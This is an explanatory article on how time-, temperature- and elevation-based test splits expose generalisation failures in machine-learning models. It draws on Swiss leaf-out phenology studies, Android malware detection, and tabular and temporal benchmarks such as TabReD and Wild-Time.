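# Test splits by time, temperature and elevation: how they expose generalisation failure in machine-learning models

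## Why a random test split can hide failure

A test split is the part of a dataset that developers withhold from a machine-learning model during fitting and later use to check its predictions. Most developers choose it at random. A random test split estimates how well the model will predict more records of the same kind, but users often need to know more than that. They may want to run the model in a warmer decade or on a new generation of sensors, where it can fail despite an excellent random-split score. One remedy is to test on records that differ from the training records in a known way, such as those from the latest years, the warmest years or the sites at the highest elevations.

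### What a random split measures

The data come in pairs, each with an input x and a target y that the model should predict from x. Developers usually divide the pairs into three sets. The fitting algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on the training set. The developers use the validation set to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep, and they use the test set once, at the end. In *Deep learning meets tree phenology modeling*, Sainte Fare Garnot, Spafford and colleagues (2024) predicted when Swiss trees put out their leaves, using 70% of their records for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They ran their neural network through the training data up to 300 times, kept the version with the best validation score and reported its test score. They needed the test set because the best of up to 300 versions tends to score a little better on the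 validation data than it would on new data.

When records are assigned purely by chance, the training, validation and test sets are all samples from one joint distribution, P(x, y). The average test error is then a fair estimate of the average error on any later records from P(x, y). González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call this the IID ("independent and identically distributed") assumption and describe it as fundamental to most machine learning. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) defines the total shift as the mutual information I(xy; t), which measures how much knowing the set t that a pair (x, y) was assigned to reveals about the pair. It is zero when t depends only on random noise. In the Swiss study's random split, the training and test sets differed by 0.00 °C in mean annual temperature and by 0.0 days in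 average spring date. Such a test cannot show how a degree of warming would change the model's errors, however many records it contains.

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained networks to recognise a phone's position in two underground mines from small distortions of the Earth's magnetic field. On matched configurations, the random split overstated performance by 0.14 compared with a test on phones absent from the training data, and by 0.41 compared with a test on people absent from it, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The ranking of input formats on the random split also did not predict their ranking on the harder tests, so a developer who used it to choose a format could have chosen a poor one. Platte and colleagues keep the random split only as a declared upper bound.

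Part of that gap is instead due to leakage, which means that the test records are not really new. The networks take overlapping windows of the same recording as input, and a random split can put one window in the training set and its near-duplicate in the test set. The Swiss record has a version of this problem, though probably a milder one. A random split is likely to place every site and every year in all three sets, so a model tested on a site's spring of 1990 has probably trained on data from the same site in 1989 and from its neighbours in 1990.

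### The Swiss leaf-out record

Phenology is the study of recurring events in plant and animal life, such as the opening of leaves. Volunteers for the Swiss Phenology Network, run by the federal weather service MeteoSwiss, have recorded the dates of such events since 1951, following a common protocol. Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues used the network's records up to 2022 from 175 sites, which lie between 200 and 1,930 metres above sea level and have mean annual temperatures from 1.5 to 14.1 °C. For each site they extracted daily values of seven variables, covering temperature, precipitation, pressure and day length, from a weather grid with 100-metre resolution. The grid is interpolated, so x is only an estimate of the weather at the tree.

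The target y is the day of the year on which leaves unfold or, for larch and spruce, needles emerge. The first study also predicted autumn colouring. Both Swiss studies split the data by site-year, which is one site in one year, with its weather series and the dates observed there. Beech and larch from the same site-year share the same x, so they stay on the same side of the split.

*MIRANDA* (Jiang, Wegner and Sainte Fare Garnot, 2026) reused the record to test a training method for a changing climate, and split the data by year, annual temperature and elevation. For each site-year, the model takes 365 days of weather data, starting in the autumn before the leaves open, with seven values per day, or 2,555 in total.

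The two papers' observation counts are inconsistent. The first study has 67,800 observations of nine species, 43,277 from spring and 24,523 from autumn. Jiang and colleagues report the same total for only five species, for which they predict only spring dates. The first study's table lists the spring records for those five as 5,557 for horse chestnut, 6,307 for beech, 7,193 for larch, 6,430 for hazel and 6,353 for spruce, a total of 31,840. This is less than half of 67,800, and it is the better starting point for judging how much data supports a spring test score. The choice of species makes sense, since records of the other four begin only in 1996.

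### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(y|x) is the distribution of leaf-out dates for a given weather series, and P(x|y) is the distribution of weather series for a given leaf-out date. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these distributions change between the training and test data.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same, in the strict sense | In the leaf-out record |
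|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y\|x) | Springs get warmer; trees respond to a given spring as before |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x\|y) | Early dates become commoner; the weather behind any given date keeps its old distribution |
| Concept shift | P(y\|x) | P(x), in some definitions | The same weather now leads to a different date |

Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift" or "prevalence shift". Definitions of concept shift vary. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) requires P(x) to stay the same when the inputs cause the target, whereas González and colleagues place no condition on P(x). The medical survey's example of concept shift is a hazy pattern in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

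Causal direction helps in choosing between the first two rows. According to *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, covariate shift is the natural assumption when x causes y, and label shift when y causes x, as a disease causes its symptoms. Weather causes leaf-out, so strict label shift would be an odd description of a warming climate. Covariate shift is more plausible, but that assumption can still fail. If the seven variables leave out something that affects leaf-out, such as soil water, and its relation to the recorded weather differs between training and test years, then P(y|x) changes even though the trees themselves have not changed.

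#### Why strict covariate shift and strict label shift exclude each other

An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose half the training springs are warm and half cold, and leaves open early in 80% of warm springs and 20% of cold ones. The probability of early leaf-out is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. In the test years, 80% of springs are warm and the trees respond exactly as before, which is strict covariate shift. The probability of early leaf-out rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so P(y) has changed. But among springs with early leaf-out, the share that are warm also rises, from 0.40/0.50 = 80% to 0.64/0.68 = 94%. This is not strict label shift, because P(x|y) has changed too.

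The general argument takes a few lines. Write P for the training distribution and P′ for the test distribution. Under strict covariate shift the factor P(y|x) cancels:

P′(x, y) / P(x, y) = P′(x) / P(x)

Under strict label shift P(x|y) cancels instead:

P′(x, y) / P(x, y) = P′(y) / P(y)

In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) derives this dependence on x alone or on y alone in a form that also covers continuous targets such as dates. If both assumptions held, P′(x)/P(x) would equal P′(y)/P(y) for every x and y that occur together. If two different springs can both end in leaf-out on 20 April, both have the same ratio as that date, and so does any third spring that shares another date with either of them. If such links connect all the data, the ratio is the same everywhere. Both distributions must add up to 1, so the ratio is 1 and nothing has shifted.

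Both strict definitions can hold at once when the data fall into separate blocks with no links between them. González and colleagues give a case with two classes whose inputs occupy two intervals that do not overlap. If the classes are equally common in training but split 90 to 10 in the test, the test-to-training ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 throughout one interval and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 throughout the other. Dive into Deep Learning calls such cases "degenerate" and mentions labels that follow from the input with certainty. Leaf-out dates are different because similar weather can give different dates, and different springs can give the same date.

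The ratios are also valid only if every kind of record in the test set had some chance of appearing in training, an assumption Tasche calls "rather strong". A test set of the warmest years can violate it. If a spring is warmer than any in the training distribution, P(x) is zero under that distribution and the ratio has no finite value. The training data cannot show whether P(y|x) "stays the same" for such a spring, so that is a question for plant physiology.

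#### The looser use of "label shift"

Applied papers often use "label shift" for any change in P(y). Jiang and colleagues, for example, describe climate change as a covariate shift (warmer records) combined with a label shift (earlier spring dates). That description is correct in the loose sense, since warmer springs bring earlier leaves, but close to a contradiction in the strict sense. González and colleagues warn that not every change in P(y) is a label shift in the strict sense, and the invented springs above are an example of one that is not.

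*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) objects that strict covariate shift and strict label shift both rule out simultaneous changes in features and labels, which often occur in real data. This is too strong as a statement about P(x) and P(y), because both changed in the example under pure covariate shift. The strict assumptions rule out separate changes to the features and the labels. Tasche studies a wider family of shifts that allows separate changes, in which the ratio P′(x, y)/P(x, y) is a function of x times a function of y. Any shift in this family is equivalent to a strict label shift followed by a strict covariate shift, although the end result need not satisfy either definition.

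In a shifted test, a histogram of earlier dates shows that P(y), the distribution of those dates, has changed, but not whether the trees still respond to weather as they did. If that response has changed, even a model that learned the old one well may be wrong.

### Scores and baselines

If leaf-out in three test site-years falls on days 100, 110 and 120 of the year, and a model predicts days 104, 110 and 117, its errors are 4, 0 and −3 days.

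The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, and it has the same units as the target. Here it is √((16 + 0 + 9)/3) = 2.9 days. Because the errors are squared, one error of ten days raises the RMSE more than five errors of two days.

R² sets the squared errors against the spread of the test dates around their own mean, which is day 110:

R² = 1 − 25/(100 + 0 + 100) = 0.875

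A perfect model has an R² of 1, and R² is negative when the squared errors exceed the spread of the observed dates. The formula printed by Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues has the predicted dates in the denominator instead of the observed ones. This looks like a typesetting error, because their reported scores fit the usual definition. A constant prediction gets an R² of 0.00 on the random split, whereas the printed formula would give a large negative number.

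That constant prediction is the null model, which ignores the weather and always predicts the mean date of the training set. If the training mean is day 114, its errors on the three site-years are 14, 4 and −6 days, its RMSE is √(248/3) = 9.1 days and its R² is 1 − 248/200 = −0.24. If the training mean were day 110, the same as the test mean, the R² would be zero. The null model's R² is therefore negative only when the training and test means differ.

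A process-based model has a few parameters and equations that describe a known mechanism. The simplest ones for spring add up warmth above a base temperature from a starting date and predict that the leaves open when the total reaches a threshold. With a base of 5 °C and a threshold of 100 degree-days, days at 12 °C contribute 7 degree-days each, so the leaves open on the 15th day (100/7 ≈ 14.3). At 15 °C they open on the 10th. These figures are illustrative; researchers fit the real ones to the training data. The M1 model, which both Swiss studies use, also accounts for day length and has four free parameters, while PhenoFormer, the first study's neural network, has about 35,000.

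There is reason to expect a model like M1 to cope with a warmer spring, because a warmer spring reaches the warmth threshold sooner. The network has no comparable mechanism built in. But M1's equations have no term for winter cold, although buds normally need a spell of cold before they respond to warmth. A test on mild winters could expose this omission if some of those winters were not cold enough for the buds.

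### What the builder of a shifted test has to decide

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and that no single answer is right. Whoever builds a split therefore has to decide first which change it should imitate. For the Swiss trees that change is a warmer climate, which a split can only approximate by using the year, temperature or elevation of each record. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark method for trajectory prediction, recommends re-splitting existing data because format and quality then stay fixed and only the induced shift varies. That is optimistic for a dataset that covers as many years as the Swiss one, because the number of observation sites grew over the decades and the latest years therefore differ from the early ones in more than their weather.

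The next step is to choose which end of the ranking to hold out, how much of it, and whether to hold out whole years, whole sites or single site-years. A more extreme test set lies further from the training data, but it is also smaller, and the model cannot learn from any warm year placed in it. Some changes are too extreme for a test to reveal anything useful about the model. Dive into Deep Learning imagines a world in which all cats become dogs overnight while the pictures stay the same, a change for which no training data could prepare a model.

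A test score needs to be compared with other scores, because some years are easier to predict than others, whatever the model, and a change in error does not by itself measure lost skill. An RMSE of nine days on the warmest years is hard to interpret without the same model's RMSE on a random split, and the RMSEs of a null model and a four-parameter process-based model on the same warm years.

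## Splitting by time

A chronological split puts the earlier records in the training set, later ones in the validation set and the latest in the test set. This simulates training a model at some past date and then using it on the data that came next. The method requires little more than reliable dates. Keeping later information out of training is harder, because it can enter through labels, summary statistics or a pretrained model as well as through the records themselves.

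### Building the split

Sorting records by the date on which the whole record, including the target, would have been available is safer than sorting by the date of the event, because the target is often known only later. A lender knows an applicant's income on the day of the application but learns only months later whether the borrower defaulted. If loans are sorted by application date and the training period ends on 31 December, a December loan marked "defaulted" includes an outcome that nobody knew at the time.

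Which weather data count as available depends on how people will use the model. Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues give their network the weather of the whole calendar year plus the last 100 days of the year before, so a prediction of leaf-out in April draws on weather up to December. That would be invalid for a forecast issued in March. But both Swiss studies are meant for projections from climate simulations, which provide the whole year's weather before anyone makes a prediction.

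Long-term averages can hide the same problem. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) attaches climate averages for 1981–2010 to observations of Danish fungi and holds out the years after 2021. These averages are harmless because they end long before the cut. If the cut were at the end of 2005, every training record would carry an average that includes five years from the test period.

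The cut dates must leave a test period long enough to include several instances of whatever varies. For the Swiss trees, that means several springs. Sites in the same spring share much of their weather, so even hundreds of site-years from a single spring mostly test the model on that one spring.

Some splits also need a gap between training and test data. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, describe an Australian dataset used to predict whether the electricity price will rise or fall. Under a random split, models that look up similar training records reach nearly 100% accuracy, presumably because the training set contains the records just before and after each test record. A chronological split removes most of this advantage, but the first test records still come soon after the last training records. Discarding the records from a period around the cut separates them.

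Whether to leave a gap between the training and test periods depends on how the model will be used. If the operator will retrain it every night, the model can fairly use yesterday's price, and a gap makes the test too hard. If it will run for a year without retraining, results from the first few days overstate its accuracy. In either case, a gap is necessary when labels arrive late, as in the lending example.

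In the Swiss split, the validation decade separates the training years from the test years, but there is no gap between training and validation. In the first study, the last 100 days of 2002 appear in both the 2002 and 2003 weather series for the same site. This overlap probably matters little for spring dates, since the leaves of 2002 had opened months earlier. The 365-day series of Jiang and colleagues start and end in September, so consecutive years meet without overlapping.

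Anything computed from the data before fitting should come from the training period alone, including the means and standard deviations used to rescale inputs, the choice of features and the list of known categories. Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues subtract each weather variable's "global mean", which could include the test years. If it does, the harm is likely to be small, since the test years would affect only two numbers per variable.

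Feature selection can leak much more information from the test period. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, study Android apps described by over two million features and use a classifier's weights to pick the 10,000 most important. A selection that also used apps from the test years would favour features that became useful only later. Rubachev and colleagues take similar care with categories. If a value appears in the validation or test data but not in the training data, they encode it as "unknown", as a deployed model would have to.

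Domain adaptation is a deliberate exception to the rule. Jiang and colleagues train on weather from the validation and test years, but not on the leaf-out dates. They can justify this because climate simulations would supply the future weather, but it gives the adapted model information that an ordinary model lacks.

### One cut or several

A single cut gives a result for one pair of periods, and another cut might give a different one. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of changes over time, define a procedure for each approach. With a fixed cut, they train on everything up to one date and report the average score over the later periods, along with the score in the worst of them. With a rolling cut, they update the model period by period and test each version on the next K periods. If R(i, j) is the score on period j of the model as it stood after period i, and there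 are n cuts, the rolling average is

Average = (1 / nK) × Σᵢ Σⱼ R(i, j), with j running from i + 1 to i + K

Some invented accuracies show what the extra cuts add:

| Training ends | One year later | Two years later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 80% | 74% | 77.0% |
| 2017 | 82% | 79% | 80.5% |
| 2018 | 76% | 70% | 73.0% |
| Average | 79.3% | 74.3% | 76.8% |

A developer would report 80.5% accuracy from the 2017 cut alone, or 73% from the 2018 cut alone. Comparing all three cuts also shows that, after each one, accuracy falls by about five points between the first and second year after training.

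One drawback of the rolling cut is that the developer has to train several models, the earliest on little data. If each training set contains everything up to its cut, the later models have more data, so their scores may improve even if the test years are no easier. A sliding window of fixed length avoids this by dropping the oldest records. A rolling test one or two years ahead also reveals little about how a model will perform in thirty years. If the model has to work that far ahead, a single distant cut may be the better choice.

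Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues ran each configuration ten times. They drew new sets for each run of the random splits, but kept the chronological split fixed and changed only the random seed. The variation between those ten chronological runs therefore doesn't measure how the scores would change with a different test decade. For the process-based models, they also ran the rolling test with 30-year windows. Models fitted to 1951–1980, for instance, predicted 1981–2010 at sites outside the training data, and the errors were on average 0.7 days smaller than at such sites in the training period.

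Picek and colleagues propose a test in which the time cutoff moves forward with every observation. The model classifies the test photographs in chronological order and may use all earlier observations for each one. This suits methods that keep learning during use, and the score measures the model together with its updating procedure.

### The Swiss chronological split

Both Swiss studies train on 1951–2002, validate on 2003–2012 and test on 2013–2022. The first study also has a split that assigns whole years to the three sets at random. The table gives the test mean minus the training mean.

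| Split in the first study | Annual temperature | Spring date | Autumn date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random site-years | 0.00 °C | 0.0 days | +0.2 days |
| Random whole years | −0.07 °C | +0.4 days | −0.6 days |
| Chronological | +0.91 °C | −4.0 days | +3.9 days |

In the random-year split, the training data contain no records from the test years, but those years are about as warm as the training years. The chronological split also holds out whole years, but they are warmer than the training years. If a model does well on random site-years and badly on random whole years, it has probably relied on other sites' records from the same spring. If it fails only on the chronological split, warming is a more likely cause, although other things also changed between the two periods.

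Daily maximum temperatures rose by 1.00 °C between the training and test sets, but daily minimum temperatures rose by only 0.56 °C. Jiang and colleagues, who kept only the five species with the longest records, report a rise of 0.90 °C in mean annual temperature. Larch needles emerge 6.22 days earlier in their test set, compared with an average of four days earlier for the nine species in the first study.

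The age of the records may be part of the explanation. Records for four species (birch, rowan and two kinds of lime) start only in 1996. Their training data cover just seven springs, when the climate had already warmed, so the shift to the test decade is smaller. These species supply 26% of the spring observations. They also have fewer training years than test years, so birch could score poorly because of a lack of data or well because the shift is small. The problem is worse in autumn, where five of the seven species have no records before 1996. The five long spring records are better suited to questions about warming.

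In all the splits by year, the training and test sets share sites. A model can learn that the beech at one station is always a few days late and use this in the test decade. This is a fair test if MeteoSwiss wants projections for its existing stations. It would overstate accuracy for a map of all Swiss forests, because most of those trees have no observation history. One version of the first study's network also receives each site's coordinates and elevation, which makes these local differences easier to learn. Holding out both the later years and some of the sites would test the harder case of predicting for unobserved trees, but the test set would be smaller.

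### Training on the future

Security researchers have studied what happens when a split ignores time. Published malware detectors had F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious apps that the detector catches, and its maximum is 1. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that these scores were inflated, and re-tested three Android detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

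Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so the order of the data matters. If one variant from 2016 is in the training set, a detector may recognise many others from the same family in the test set. In real use, the family would have been new to the detector. A random split therefore trains the detector on attacks that did not yet exist at the time it is supposed to be working.

Kan and colleagues extended the work to 259,230 apps from January 2014 to December 2018, training on 2014 and testing month by month on the following four years. Performance was up to 50% lower than in the biased set-ups. This drop reflects the correction of both an error concerning time and an unrealistic proportion of malware in the data. They kept malware at about 10%, with monthly values between 8% and 12%. Because the 50% is a worst case and covers both errors, it does not measure the usual effect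 of a random split. They also describe the drift in Windows programs and PDF files as less pronounced.

Even this careful design makes the task somewhat easier than real detection. The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on a file. Kan and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no engine flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and they left out the doubtful cases in between. An operator has to classify those cases too, and might have to wait before enough engines recognise a new attack.

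General-purpose benchmarks contain similar errors. Rubachev and colleagues found leaks in 11 of 100 datasets that researchers commonly use to compare models on tabular data. At least three of the leaks depend on time: those in the electricity prices above, a record of bicycle hire and a set of weather forecasts. In each, a random split lets the model learn from records close in time to the one it has to predict, or later than it. Another dataset includes the same Facebook post at several points in time, so a random split can put snapshots of it in both the training and test sets.

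A chronological split would not fix all 11 datasets. In one, the target is the time a graphics processor needs to multiply two matrices, and the inputs include three other measurements of that time, so the order of the records makes no difference.

Old benchmarks are also hard to re-split by time because many lack the necessary timestamps. After excluding datasets with problems, Rubachev and colleagues counted 53 in which the data could have drifted during collection, but only 15 of these had the timestamps.

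### Time-based and random tests on the same data

TabReD, their attempt at a replacement, has eight datasets, all with timestamps. The first four in the table come from competitions on the website Kaggle, and the other four come from systems in use at a large technology company.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records used | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sberbank Housing | Sale price of a property in Moscow | 20,000 | 387 |
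| Homesite Insurance | Whether a customer buys a policy | 224,000 | 296 |
| Ecom Offers | Whether a customer redeems a discount | 106,000 | 119 |
| HomeCredit Default | Whether a borrower defaults | 381,000 | 696 |
| Cooking Time | How long a restaurant needs for an order | 228,000 | 195 |
| Delivery ETA | When a grocery order arrives | 224,000 | 225 |
| Maps Routing | Travel time by car | 192,000 | 1,026 |
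| Weather | Temperature | 605,000 | 98 |

To isolate the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues slid a window over each dataset to make three time-based splits, then made three random ones with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes. They trained every model with 15 random seeds. Of the four models, XGBoost adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network, and MLP-PLR is the same network with a learned encoding for each numerical feature. TabR-S looks up similar training records for each prediction.

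Scores were generally worse on the time-based tests and varied more between seeds and splits. On six of the eight datasets, XGBoost's advantage over the neural networks shrank when the test data came from a later period, most visibly against MLP-PLR. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that tree-based models may be less robust to change, or may do well on random splits by exploiting leaks across time. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

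Rubachev and colleagues report that TabR-S beat the MLP on Cooking Time and Homesite Insurance, but they don't say which kind of split they mean. The MLP is slightly ahead on both datasets in the benchmark's standard time-based test, so they are presumably referring to the random splits. That would make sense, because TabR-S looks up similar records, which works best when the training set contains close neighbours of the test record.

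XGBoost still ranked second in the full comparison on time-based tests, with an average rank of 2.9, behind an ensemble of MLP-PLR networks at 2.4. A single MLP-PLR averaged 3.8, the plain MLP 5.0 and TabR 6.0. Someone who had chosen XGBoost using a random split would still have chosen well, but would have overestimated its lead.

A second comparison in the same paper is weaker evidence about the effect of time. Retrieval models and longer training schedules had clearly improved results on an older benchmark, but most of those gains disappeared on TabReD. TabReD's datasets also have many more features, often noisy or correlated, so either the features or the time-based splits could be responsible.

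### How large the drop was in Wild-Time

Before TabReD, Wild-Time was the main attempt to measure the effect of time across several fields. It has five datasets and six tasks. In some tasks, the training and test data are far apart in time. For example, models in the yearbook task learn to identify a student's gender from school portraits taken before 1970 and are tested on portraits taken up to 2013. In other tasks, the gap is short. For privacy, the hospital records give only a three-year period for each admission, so Yao and colleagues could place the cut only between periods.

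They compared each test score with a score on records held out at random from the training years. The results below are for ordinary training. All are accuracies except the mortality score, which measures how reliably the model ranks patients who died above those who survived.

| Task | Training years | Later years | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
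| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Field of a research preprint | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

The average drop across the six pairs of scores is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score, which is the better figure for ordinary training. Yao and colleagues give the average drop as 20%, and Rubachev and colleagues repeat that number. The larger figure might include the other training methods, several of which did worse on later data.

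Neither figure is an estimate for a typical application, because Yao and colleagues included a dataset only if performance dropped substantially between the training and test years. This made a large average drop almost inevitable. The benchmark shows that such drops occur in several fields, but not how common they are.

Accuracy also did not always decline steadily with distance from the cut. On the yearbook portraits it was higher for 1991–1996 than for 1981–1986, and in the worst test period it fell to 63.1%, compared with an average of 79.5%. A developer who tested on only a few of those years could have reached very different conclusions depending on which years they chose.

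In Wild-Time, Yao and colleagues also tested 13 training methods, including several designed for shifting data, and found none consistently more robust than ordinary training. This was the paper's other main finding, and it has held up better than the headline number. Two years later, TabReD tested two methods and found that neither improved on the plain MLP. One aligned the network's internal features across nine successive blocks of time, and the other refitted the last layer to the most recent 20% of the training data. In 2026 Jiang and colleagues found that even the best adaptation methods raised R² by only 0.01 on the Swiss chronological split.

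### When the list of species changes

In species recognition, the set of labels changes over time, as do the inputs. FungiTastic contains about 350,000 expert-labelled observations from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, collected over twenty years. The training data run to the end of 2021, the validation data are from 2022 and the test data are from 2023. In a smaller version restricted to six genera, the training set has 215 species, the validation set 196 and the test set 193.

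Some fungi in the later years belong to species that are missing from the training set, so Picek and colleagues use two versions of the test. The closed version leaves these species out. The open version labels them "unknown" and scores whether the model identifies them as new. The open test is closer to what a user of an identification app would experience, while the closed test makes it easier to see whether recognition of familiar species has got worse.

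Splitting by year can also coincide with a change in the data. FungiTastic supplies up to twenty years of monthly weather for each observation, but the climate maps behind it end in 2020, so an observation from 2023 lacks the most recent years. A classifier that uses the weather could therefore do worse on 2023 observations than on earlier ones because of the missing values, even if the fungi had not changed. The project's documentation page *Chronological / Domain Shift* mentions substantial drops in accuracy across years but gives no figures, so the size of the overall effect is hard to judge.

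### Pretrained models that know the test period

A cut date controls only the data that the developer handles. Many developers start with a model pretrained on a large collection of text, images or time series from elsewhere, then fine-tune it on the local training set. If that collection includes data from after the cut date, the model may already have learned something about the test period. Picek and colleagues note in their introduction that the training data of large language and vision models may cover the entire internet at some point in time.

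In the simplest case, the collection contains the test records themselves. FungiTastic's photographs and labels can be downloaded, so a model pretrained on web data from 2025 could have seen the 2023 test set with its labels. The cut at the end of 2021 would then not have kept the test data out of training.

General knowledge of the test period can help a pretrained model, even if no test record leaks. For the news headlines, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model released in 2019, and split the data at 2015. DistilBERT's pretraining text may well include articles written after 2015, which could have taught it the names and events in later headlines. If so, the nine-point drop in the table understates the drop that a model from 2015 would have shown.

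Later information can also leak through an input. FungiTastic includes descriptions of most of its photographs, written by a pretrained vision-language model. Someone could train a classifier only on photographs from before 2022 and still give it descriptions written by a model whose training data included later ones. The model was prompted to describe only visible features such as colour and shape, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

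Whether pretraining leaks test information into a time-series model depends on which series it included. Having seen Swiss weather up to 2024 would help a model little in predicting leaf-out dates, because the weather of each test year is already an input. Having seen leaf-out dates from the same trees would be a serious leak, and dates from a neighbouring country that had the same early spring might be one too. The networks in the two Swiss studies avoid this problem because they start from random parameters and learn leaf-out dates only from the training years.

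The clean part of a test period begins at the cut date or at the end of the pretraining data, whichever is later. For a model pretrained on relevant data up to 2024, the Swiss record has no clean test years left, because it stops in 2022. Picek and colleagues note that experts and volunteers keep producing new labelled observations, so a benchmark's maintainers can move its test set to later dates. The developer then has to know when the pretraining data end. If that date is uncertain, scores for each month or year may help. A sudden fall near the suspected date would suggest that the model had relied on data it saw in pretraining, though a real change in the world at that time could cause a similar fall.

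## Splitting by temperature

In a temperature split, the developer ranks the records from coldest to warmest and holds out one end, usually the warm end. This selects for warmth directly, whereas a chronological split gives a warm test set only because the climate warmed during the record, and it also brings in everything else that changed over the same years. The test can show different things depending on whether the developer ranks years, single site-years or climate zones, or tests on a simulated climate instead.

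| What the developer holds out | What stays roughly the same | What changes besides temperature |
|---|---|---|
| The warmest whole years | The sites and their trees | The date, if the climate warmed during the record |
| The warmest single site-years | The observing method | The mix of sites, because low sites are warmer |
| Whole climate zones | The years, if both sets cover the same dates | Soils, vegetation, day length and the density of stations |
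| A simulated warmer climate | The places and, in some designs, the sequence of weather | The "true" answers, which now come from a simulator |

### Ranking years or site-years

Mean annual temperature varies by more than 12 °C across the Swiss sites, far more than it varies from year to year. Ranking individual site-years by temperature would therefore mostly rank the sites, with valley stations at the warm end in almost any year. Holding out the warmest site-years would amount to holding out the lowest elevations.

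Ranking years by anomaly, their departure from the site's own long-term mean, keeps the mix of sites balanced between the training and test sets. Suppose a valley station averages 10 °C and a mountain station 4 °C. A valley year at 10.2 °C has an anomaly of +0.2 °C and a mountain year at 5.5 °C has one of +1.5 °C, so the mountain year goes into the test set and the valley year into training. However, the mountain year is still colder than every year in the valley, so a model that has learned one response for all sites may not need to extrapolate to predict it.

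Splitting by site-year also brings back a leak from the random split, because neighbouring sites share much of their weather. If one station's anomaly falls just above the cut and its neighbour's just below, the same spring appears in both sets. Ranking whole years prevents this, but it requires a single temperature for each year, which a growing network can distort. In an invented example, only a valley station reports in 1960, at 10 °C. By 2020 a second station also reports, and both are 1 °C warmer than their averages, at 11 and 5 °C. The average over reporting stations is then 8 °C, so 2020 ranks as colder than 1960. Averaging over the same sites every year avoids this distortion, and a weather grid makes it possible because it covers years in which nobody recorded the trees.

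### The Swiss temperature split

Jiang and colleagues ranked whole years by mean annual temperature. They tested on the warmest 15% of years, validated on the next warmest 15% and trained on the rest. For the 72 years from 1951 to 2022, that is about 11 test years, 11 validation years and 50 training years.

In the temperature split, the test years were 1.23 °C warmer than the training years, and larch needles emerged almost 8 days earlier. In the chronological split, the differences were 0.90 °C and 6.22 days. Needles emerged 6.9 days earlier per degree in the chronological split and a little under 6.5 days earlier per degree in the temperature split, so both splits test a model on much the same kind of change, but the change is roughly a third larger in the temperature split.

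The temperature split resembles the time split because warm years cluster in recent decades. The 11 warmest years probably include much of the period since 2013. The splits differ in that the temperature split puts cool recent years in the training set and warm early years in the test set. If the model does worse on recent warm years than on equally warm early ones, something other than temperature has probably changed. This check is weak, though, because there may be only two or three warm early years.

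Developers can separate warmth from date more cleanly by fitting a long-term trend to the annual temperatures and ranking the years by their departure from it. Every decade can then contribute both warm and cool years. However, the temperature shift is smaller, because part of the 1.23 °C comes from the trend. I expect few developers to accept a smaller shift when they want to imitate a warmer climate, but a second split of this kind could help explain a failure on the main split.

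Splitting by annual temperature is also questionable. Larch needles and beech leaves emerge in spring, so a hot summer or autumn later that year can't affect when they emerge, but it can put a year with an ordinary spring in the test set. Ranking years by mean temperature from February to April would select early springs more directly. Ranking them by winter temperature would suit a test of how M1 performs without a term for winter cold.

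The training and test sets share sites, as in the chronological split, but the temperature split does not simulate a forecast, because a model may train on a cool year and then predict an earlier, warm one. This matters little if the aim is to test whether a response learned in cool springs still holds in warm ones.

### Klemeš's test for river models

Hydrologists worked on the same problem decades earlier. Their models predict river flow from rainfall and temperature, with parameters calibrated on past flows. In *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, Klemeš (1986) proposed a hierarchy of tests, with harder tests for more difficult intended uses. The easiest test calibrates and tests the model on separate periods from the same river. Another tests the model on a neighbouring catchment (the area of land that drains into a river). For a change of climate, the differential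 split-sample test calibrates the model on wet years and tests it on dry ones, then does the reverse. The hardest test changes both the catchment and the climate.

Running the test in both directions helps separate two causes of a bad score. Dry years may be hard to predict. If so, a model calibrated on other dry years will also do badly on them. If only the model calibrated on wet years does badly, the change in climate is the more likely cause. The Swiss temperature split runs only from cool to warm.

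Klemeš wrote that his scheme contained no original ideas, and that even complete success in it was necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. A river model that performs well in the driest years on record may still fail in a climate drier than any on record.

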